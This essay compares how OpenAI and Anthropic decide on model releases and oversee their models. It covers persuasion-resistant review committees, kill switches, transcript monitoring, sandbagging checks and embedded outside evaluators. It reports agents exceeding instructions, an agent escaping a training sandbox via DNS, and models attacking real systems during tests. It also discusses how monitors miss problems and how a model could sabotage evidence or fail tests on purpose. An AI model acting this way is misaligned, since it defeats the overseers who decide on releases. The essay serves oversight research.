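A rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on the committee's scepticism. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of winning over anyone who talks to it, and a committee of five decides by majority. Without a barrier, the model wins over a majority about 0.9% of the time, if the five are independent. With a barrier, and assuming that one unconvinced whisperer is enough to stop the release, the model must win over both whisperers in a pair, which has a probability of 1%. The committee must then follow their report, which it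 does with probability *t*, so the risk is 1% × *t*.

At the other extreme, whatever works on one person works on everyone. The risk is then 10% without the barrier and 10% × *t* with it. In both cases the barrier multiplies the risk by roughly *t*. It gives almost no protection if the committee nearly always follows its whisperers, but cuts the risk by about 80% if the committee would follow a captured pair only one time in five.

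This result depends on having two whisperers. With only one, the risk is 10% × *t*, so if people's reactions are independent, letting the whole committee talk to the model is safer unless *t* is below about 9%. Non-infection lowers *t* by ruling out borrowed technique, but it doesn't reduce ordinary trust in an expert.

### From the first conversation to the release vote

The post doesn't say what whisperers report or to whom, so this example fills in those steps. A company finishes a model version on 1 March. Software first runs set tasks on it, as niplav recommends, so that the developers learn something before anyone talks to it. Two pairs of whisperers start on 4 March. On 12 March a whisperer from one pair urges a friend in engineering to chat with the model, and the company removes the whisperer from the job the next day. On 15 March the other pair reports that the model invents legal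 advice. Engineers retrain it, which makes it a modified model, so the checks start again and the committee's meeting moves from 20 March to 3 April.

At that meeting the committee receives:

- scores from the set tasks, for both versions
- a report from each pair, with the two members' findings kept separate if the company follows MarkelKori
- confirmation that nobody has modified the model since the last check
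- a note about the whisperer who lost his job, if someone thinks to include it.

It never sees:

- the conversations themselves, including how the model responded when a whisperer pushed back
- the replies that one whisperer withheld from the other
- how the model behaves when hundreds of engineers use it all day
- how far the whisperers' opinion of the model changed over the month.

The note may be the most important document in the file, because it is the only direct sign that the model affected someone's behaviour. But the personnel department could easily treat it as a disciplinary matter and keep it.

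The committee could also ask for transcripts. If persuasion takes repeated back-and-forth, reading someone else's conversation should be safer than having one, though a long transcript would still expose the committee to a lot of the model's own writing. A few excerpts would be a reasonable compromise if someone outside the pair chooses them, because a whisperer who has grown fond of the model would probably pick its best moments without meaning to mislead anyone.

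### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that the arrangement is too burdensome for the danger it addresses. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* considers extreme persuasion of individuals unlikely to be a serious threat for now and recommends working on more tractable defences. Some of the rules, however, take little effort and are useful anyway. For example, barring testers from changing access permissions also gives thieves less reason to bribe them. The same review calls for more research on long-term influence and dependency, and niplav worries about models that build trust and exploit it later.

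The main drawback is delay. If the checks take ten days and the training team changes the model every five, each version is replaced before its checks finish. The company would have to stop changing the model during each check, or make the checks much faster, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

A small team also finds faults more slowly. Niplav proposes that people take an hour's break after each hour with the model, so two pairs could manage about eight hours of conversation in a working day. If 400 employees each used the model for an hour a day, they would manage 400 hours. A fault that shows up once in 1,000 hours would take those employees two or three days to find, and the two pairs about six months. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that some faults emerge only in wider use.

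The best reply is that the rule only delays wider use inside the company, so staff could still find the fault before the public release. During the delay, less use gives a dangerous model fewer chances to do damage. Automated tests can partly make up for the reduced use, at least for faults somebody thought to test for.

The whisperers' isolation is a harder problem. A LessWrong post by Yitz from around the same time, which Dakara and plex list as *Take Precautionary Measures Against Superhuman AI Persuasion*, advises readers to cut down their direct use of chatbots. Yitz argues that the longer you spend arguing with someone, the more likely you are to influence them. Yitz's grandparents publicly promised not to buy a timeshare, then spent several hours with a salesman in exchange for a free holiday, and bought one. By this reasoning, the whisperers' opinion of the model is the least trustworthy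 in the company, because they have spent the most time with it.

A company can closely monitor eight people, as police forces try to do with officers who handle informants, but not thousands. It could also appoint more whisperers and give each of them fewer hours. Each would then be less exposed to the model but would know it less well, and the company would have more people to watch.

Finally, the rule may come too late for companies where nearly everyone already works with AI. Employees who have used one version for a year will already be familiar with much of how its successor behaves, and the whisperers may write their reports with the old version's help. The barrier can still work for each new version, since staff could keep using the old one until the checks are over. But if persuasion is gradual, as niplav assumes, the danger grows over months of daily use, when the barrier no longer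 applies to anyone except the whisperers.

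## OpenAI: a safety group reviews, executives decide, a board committee oversees

OpenAI has no equivalent of niplav's whisperers. Its employees start using a new model for ordinary work while the company is still deciding whether to release it, and its published rules cover who advises, who decides and who can reverse the decision. Most of these rules are in the *Preparedness Framework*, whose newest public version appears to date from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced plans to revise it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, so some details may soon change.

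### The advisory group, the chief executive and the board

The framework covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. In each area OpenAI has set a High threshold, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. Before a release, staff run automated tests and summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain.

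Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". He or his designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The chief executive can decline to reappoint a member who objects too often.

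The group has more control over an earlier step, determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and, in doubtful cases, whether the framework applies. If it finds that a model is below High, it can recommend taking no further action, and the chief executive then has no objection to overrule. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he has formal authority over the release, but the group may have much of the real authority because it classifies the model.

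The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair, The Decoder reported that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the framework, however, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, says the committee can require the company to reduce risks. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an example of the committee blocking a release.

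The committee's information comes mostly from the people it oversees. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The contact may be more useful than the reports, because it lets the committee ask staff questions that the chief executive didn't choose.

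It is less clear who now produces the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI did disband the team, some evaluators may now report to managers whose projects they test, which the framework does not prohibit.

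### Training, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The table draws on the post, the framework and details from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post.

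| Stage | Main evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Monitoring, and attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out of isolation | Sometimes the advisory group | Not named | The board committee may oversee |
| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | The advisory group, for major new agents | The chief executive or a designee, for major new agents | The board can reverse the decision |
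| External deployment | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts from internal use | The advisory group | The chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse the decision |

The rules are vaguest at the research stage. OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and doesn't name the person who makes them. Yet research can involve larger experiments than public use does. As 日本時事新聞 notes, OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, and it runs such experiments before a model has finished its safety training.

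The framework's one strict rule for this stage is that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended many other jobs, but let some Astra training continue in environments that met new security requirements. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on if those requirements count as the safeguards it calls for, and the chief executive has the final say on that too.

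Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that the suspension would last until teams met the requirements. "That's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads," she said, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her title covers both the research that the rule delays and the safety work that justifies the delay. That may make the rule easier to enforce, because researchers can't dismiss it as another department's demand, but it also leaves one executive to settle conflicts between research and safety.

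Internal deployment is riskier because it connects a model to the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, requires a written justification for accepting the risk of the models it covers. The justification must be informed by the advisory group's recommendations and include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This is useful because colleagues can check for those conditions once they start using the model. However, the document covers only some cases of internal use, and its section on accepting risk doesn't name an approver.

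Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use. It now monitors all internal use of frontier models, but people see very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reporting that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 sessions with internal coding agents went to further review. The alerts in the release file therefore depend heavily on what an automated monitor classifies as suspicious.

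### Who may use the model

No rule in these documents stops members of the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee from using a model they are about to judge, or limits their contact with its developers. Employees use new models for practical work, so the executives presumably do too.

The Preparedness Framework comes closest to such a rule in a passage on security. To stop thieves and disloyal employees, the passage limits access to systems and data according to what each job requires, and it mentions "separation of duties". It also calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Accepting the remaining risk of a new model may require fewer approvals than that.

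OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category in the April 2025 version of the framework because its harms didn't fit the company's definition of severe, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does include "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may be the best defence. Such monitoring makes sense for propaganda campaigns, OpenAI's main example, but it starts too late to protect against a model that wins over an executive before the vote.

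Monitoring of internal use could in principle catch a model that lobbies for its own release. But at that stage OpenAI especially wants to catch models that take data out of the company or send secrets to the wrong place. A model could give an executive a flattering account of its own test results without doing either.

The framework gives ordinary staff some ways to object. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected breaches. An engineer who has seen a model misbehave could therefore find out whether the advisory group knew. 日本時事新聞 adds that any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and that the advisory group decides, rather than just advises, when there is disagreement about whether to do so.

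### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal had first reported. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

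Customers pay for persistence. A test that counts completed tasks would probably have shown GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement, including on tasks it completed by going beyond its instructions. An executive who saw only those scores would have had little reason to hesitate. Someone had to examine how the model got its results, and the researchers' concerns had to reach a person who could act on them. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt something was off.

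NPR's account doesn't cover what happened between the researchers' warning and Jain's statement. The advisory group may have recommended against release, and Altman may have agreed. Altman may instead have withdrawn the model before the group met, or designated someone else to decide. The board committee may have asked for the delay. It is also unclear whether the researchers found the problem in formal tests or in everyday use, and whether the person who decided had used the model.

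If the group objected and the chief executive would have preferred to go ahead, the case is good evidence that the group has influence. If he already wanted to wait, the case provides little evidence about what happens when he and the group disagree.

The timing makes the decision harder to interpret. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and it had paused training of its most capable models. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been unusually embarrassing that week, and the pause may have left OpenAI with no quick way to fix the model. A refusal made under less public scrutiny, with a competitor about to launch, would be a tougher test of the process.

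Still, OpenAI did refuse a release. In its November post, the company again cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has since built a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which appears in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

### Stopping a job that is already running

Very few people at OpenAI can refuse a release, but the company has given many more the power to stop a research job. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping these jobs, which *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes in some detail.

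Control Room gives each research job that uses a model an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room. After someone orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests, though the job's own code may keep running. OpenAI put the stop switch outside the job's code because researchers constantly rewrite that code, so a switch inside it would be unreliable.

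The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Models already on sale have separate shutdown systems.

A researcher or an automated monitor can trigger a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the monitor is another AI model, which watches the one in training. Giving this power widely makes sense because a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time and computing power, while a mistaken release can be impossible to undo, particularly if someone uses the model to attack a hospital or copies its abilities into another system.

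But a stop applies to one job and leaves the model available for others. Who may restart the job is more important. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. None of the reports on Control Room names the approver. In September OpenAI still called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents researchers now file are probably less rigorous than the name suggests.

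On 20 September, seven weeks before the announcement, an agent in a training exercise that involved searching sent a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. According to OpenAI's timings, reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only "2.5 hours later". It is unclear from the report whether those hours run from the agent's message or from the start of the review. In either case, most of the delay came after the review began, when the job continued for between 2 hours 12 minutes and 2 hours 30 minutes.

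Control Room's 35-second switch would have saved more than two hours if the reviewer decided quickly and then had trouble shutting the job down. It would have saved very little if the reviewer spent the time working out what had happened or looking for someone willing to make the decision.

In August, OpenAI told its safety, security and research teams that it expected them to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Under that rule, they would have had to pause the September job about 48 minutes after the agent's message, but it ran for at least another hour and 40 minutes. The rule covers only likely violations of critical security boundaries, so the reviewers may have thought it didn't apply. Otherwise, OpenAI missed its own deadline about a month after announcing it.

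In its larger, firmer response, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers against the same kind of escape. OpenAI can evidently stop a great deal of work when senior people want it to. The weak point in September was the period when a reviewer had an alert but no clear conclusion.

People can also fail to recognise that something needs to be stopped. In the months before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that they saw it in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A faster switch would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI now runs monitors, which address the problem more directly and use about 20% as much computing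 power as the models they watch.

### How the written rules compare with a stricter standard

OpenAI's framework is clearer than most about who makes the final decision. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that it was generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

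The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched its best competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so much of what is missing already exists elsewhere in the industry. Companies scored worst on having people whose job is to challenge management. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning something similar, which implies that the other eight, including OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

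These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The ratings also predate Control Room and the outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI. The missing risk officer still matters because the advisory group's members are company leaders who depend on the chief executive for their seats, and the framework doesn't give anyone the separate job of arguing against a release.

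Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that checks for evidence of use as well as written rules. A company that claims somebody can say no should be able to name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, provide a number that outsiders can measure, and point to a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can pass the last part by saying so. The next table applies the test to both of OpenAI's powers.

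| | Stopping a research job | Refusing a release |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | None; a researcher or a monitor can act | The chief executive or a designee; no name published for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Date | Announced 9 November 2026 | Framework of 15 April 2025 |
| Number | At most 35 seconds, by OpenAI's own measurement | No published count of objections or reversals found |
| A stop used or tested | No published count of jobs stopped | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |

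Neither power fully passes the test. The test may be too strict for job stops, because a switch that anyone can use is probably safer without a single owner, but it is more reasonable for releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person's name on each decision so that a committee can't obscure who is responsible, and they want challenges to come from people whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. They compare this to a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and one "no-go" stops the countdown. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead even if the advisory group says no.

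The most informative number, in their view, is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. As a rough example, suppose the advisory group objects to 80% of unsafe models. If the chief executive accepts 90% of its objections, the company stops 72% of unsafe models. If he accepts only 50%, it stops 40%, even though the group is just as good at its job and the written rules are the same. OpenAI has committed to recording the group's decisions and reasons, so it should already have most of the information it needs to publish this number.

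## Anthropic: nearly everyone uses the model, and a few people approve it

Anthropic gives release decisions to two people, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can release a model over his advisers' objections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and its version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. The policy has no procedure for settling disagreements between them, and approving deployments is one of the officer's listed duties, so either of them can probably block a release.

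### Two people decide, and two bodies hear about it

The two approvers decide on the Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Company experts draft it, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the approvers receive the report with the criticism attached. After deciding, they pass all of this to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

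| | Part in the decision | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Approves the Risk Report and the plans that depend on it, with the officer | The report, staff criticism and any outside comments |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves with the chief executive; interprets the policy | The same, plus staff reports of possible breaches |
| Board | Usually hears afterwards | The report, staff criticism and quarterly updates on reported breaches |
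| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually hears afterwards; can request an outside review | The report, staff criticism and regular briefings |

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the decision to go ahead gives a major role to a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Requiring more approvals makes sense here, since a company could use this argument to justify almost anything its competitors do. But the officer also interprets the policy, and so presumably decides whether the argument played a major role. Anthropic's rule for redactions is better, because a public report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks it is.

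Risk Reports don't coincide with releases. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require the same round of staff criticism for that analysis.

The two approvers also have more discretion than they used to. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right about the industry, but the company has given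 up a stopping rule set in advance, one of the few things that helped managers abandon failing products in Boulding's study.

### How staff can object

Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously or by name. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect the person from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

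An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release, even though nobody has broken a rule, can best object by criticizing the Risk Report. Her comments go to the board and the Trust as well as the two approvers. The chief executive can disagree with her comments but isn't supposed to withhold them.

She can only criticise the parts of the report she can read. Before July, Anthropic gave the complete report to everyone with regular clearance. Since then, it has had to give it to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. For Mythos Preview, it also had an internal Stress-Testing Team read the redacted passages and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

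### Dividing a company that runs on its own model

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote. Claude now writes more than 90% of merged code, so very few technical employees can do their jobs without it. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads when it does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

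Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In one project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to hand more of the review to AI too.

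People outside the company also have access to the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large workforce of contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with models instead of just rating prepared answers.

A rule that barred anyone who had used Claude from approving releases would therefore exclude nearly everyone at Anthropic who understands the model. The company could apply the rule more easily to the trustees and the outside directors, who don't need Claude to do their jobs. But they depend most on written reports, and they normally hear about a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The Trust could get an independent view by requesting an outside review, but according to The Next Web, it hasn't requested one.

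The policy does not stop the two approvers from using a model before they judge it. Anthropic comes closest to such a restriction in a recommendation to the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate most AI research, developers will probably need to restrict or monitor everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can get around the rules on how to use the models. This would protect the public from an executive who misused a model, but it would do little to keep the model from influencing the executive's judgement.

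Anthropic also treats widespread use as a safeguard. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" alongside its automated monitoring. An employee who sees an agent do something odd can tell a colleague, and a ban on internal use would remove these warnings along with the danger.

### One day of review before internal use

The scaling policy doesn't require even the 24-hour review that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before wide internal use. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it must then assess whether the decision to deploy the model internally still seems reasonable. These rules are useful for learning from mistakes, but they don't delay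 internal use, and Anthropic has no deadline for making the determination that starts the 30 days.

Extending the review to a week might not help much if reviewers used the extra days to run more of the same tests. Staff saw the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview during ordinary work, so a small trial would probably be more informative. Fifty employees using a new model for four hours a day would total 1,000 hours in a working week. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours, they would have about a 63% chance of seeing it before the rest of the company got access. Everyone else would have to wait a week for the company's best tool, and researchers who expect it to speed up their work would be reluctant to accept the delay.

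### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Once a model is in wide use, most of the evidence about its behaviour comes from transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. An automated second stage then removes false alarms, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals on Anthropic's report. Researchers who specialise in AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims, read about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week.

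A person therefore reads roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. A model also summarises the material and then the summaries themselves. Whoever writes the Risk Report decides which findings to include, so information about an agent's action may pass through a monitor, a filter, a summary, a researcher and an author before it reaches the chief executive.

Pistillo and colleagues took the figures of 100,000 and 50 from two different Anthropic documents, and both figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. If, for example, the monitor caught 90% of serious problems, the filter kept 80% of those, and the reader recognised 90% of what remained, Anthropic would notice about 65% of the serious problems (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) and miss the rest.

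That would be good enough for a model that often misbehaves, provided the misses are independent. The chance of Anthropic missing ten incidents in a row would be about 3 in 100,000. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could miss all ten. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic, among others, for the concern that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. They also report that Apollo Research has tested one of Anthropic's monitors by planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts. No one has yet published a similar test of the people who read the final 50.

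Pistillo and colleagues also warn that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog could take years. This is less alarming than it sounds, because 5,000 would add only 5% to the flags that the system already handles every week. The danger is a surge of serious cases that the filter rightly passes on. Reading even 500 of those would take ten weeks at the usual rate, though the company could presumably assign more readers.

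Speed matters in ordinary cases too, because an agent can do a lot in a few days. Anthropic says that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days early in a deployment.

The chain also covers only monitored activity. rud.is notes that monitoring didn't reach all agent use and that there were "simple ways to disable monitoring". Anthropic describes these only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

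### When Claude helps produce the evidence

An approver could avoid using Claude and still rely on its work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that its teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". For example, if a model helps fix the code that scores a test, a mistake in that code could change the result the approver reads in a summary, even if no one altered the summary itself.

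Anthropic also used a model to check for sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities. A sandbagging model deliberately performs badly to look less capable than it is. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on LessWrong, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from several versions of Opus 4.6 and had another Claude model grade them for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The method assumes that a sandbagging model would at least sometimes reveal this in its written reasoning. The commentary expresses doubt that this will remain true as models improve.

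The sample was also fairly small for catching rare behaviour, so Anthropic's description of the check as "lightweight" seems fair. If one transcript in 1,000 contained sandbagging, a random sample of 1,000 would include no cases about 37% of the time. If the grader detected only half of such cases, the check would find none about 61% of the time.

Better graders wouldn't solve the whole problem. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models for research, including one called Hacker-Opus, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such models from Anthropic's production models. An approver who sees a good alignment result therefore has to consider whether a misaligned model would have produced the same result.

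Claude has also searched for past problems at Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that turned out to have internet access. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic did not begin reviewing its transcripts until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the first review had missed. According to Anthropic, the set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so whoever approved it could not have known about the incident.

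The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People couldn't have read that many, since at five minutes each it would have taken nearly 400 people a year. The wider search found the same four incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, although Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

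The contractor chats are a similar case. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging, so no reviewer saw the chats. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

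In both cases, the known failure was a gap in coverage, either because staff searched an incomplete set of transcripts or because a setting stopped the system from recording them. None of these accounts describes a Claude model hiding something from the people relying on it. However, an AI reviewer that hid something well would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for missing logs, which somebody can eventually notice.

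The approvers sign the August Risk Report, and according to The Next Web, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 wrote a review of it. The report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, so an extra reader that doesn't tire is useful. But the report is about the dangers of Anthropic's own models, so the approvers shouldn't treat a review by one of them as independent. They could ask another company's model for a second review. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025.

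### Why Anthropic thinks this is enough, and what it concedes

Anthropic argues mainly from the limits of its models' abilities. To affect a release decision, a misaligned model would have to sabotage the evidence unnoticed over a long period, while many people at the company watched it work. The policy allows the case against such sabotage to be "relatively simple" at first and to rest heavily on these limits, then to draw more on monitoring, code review and restrictions as the models become more capable. Anthropic adds that none of the parts of its research it has measured run fully autonomously.

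This argument is partly circular. The evidence that a model can't carry out subtle sabotage comes largely from tests, and a model capable of subtle sabotage might also be able to fail those tests on purpose. But thousands of employees also see what the models can do in daily work, and a model that debugs very well for them can't convincingly fail a debugging test. A full separation of roles would remove this check.

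The process can also produce unwelcome conclusions. The August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment, according to The Next Web. thezvi found some of the report's disclosures alarming but on balance thought better of the company for making them voluntarily, while noting that it might have left out the worst. In an outside review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate, which shows that approvers can reach the right conclusion on grounds that wouldn't prevent a mistake the next time.

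Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for misalignment, but says it can't guarantee this because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. In the policy, it warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider carefully whether a model has manipulated "much of the key evidence". This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those alone.

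The advice applies once AI can automate research or dramatically accelerate it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a November 2026 filing for its share offering that it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. It would then have to get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, though the reviewers would still have no vote. Anthropic also said in the filing that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. It hasn't said which decisions, or what the people approving them would have to check without Claude's help.

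## Outside evaluators who have access but no vote

When Claude has helped produce the evidence for a Risk Report, Anthropic's two approvers have good reason to want a reader who doesn't work for the company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave laptops and office space to six embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can study a model and watch how staff use it, but they can't approve or block its release.

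Outside evaluation is the clearest working case of separating the people who examine a model from those who approve it. It keeps the evaluators out of the release decision, but the executives who make that decision can still use the model as much as they like.

### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

The six work for METR. Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, they can use its internal systems roughly as its own risk assessment teams do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal architecture.

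Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI, by contrast, limits its outside assessors' contact with staff. But encouragement is weaker than a right to question staff in private, which METR had proposed for all developers the day before the announcement.

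Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a cut as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

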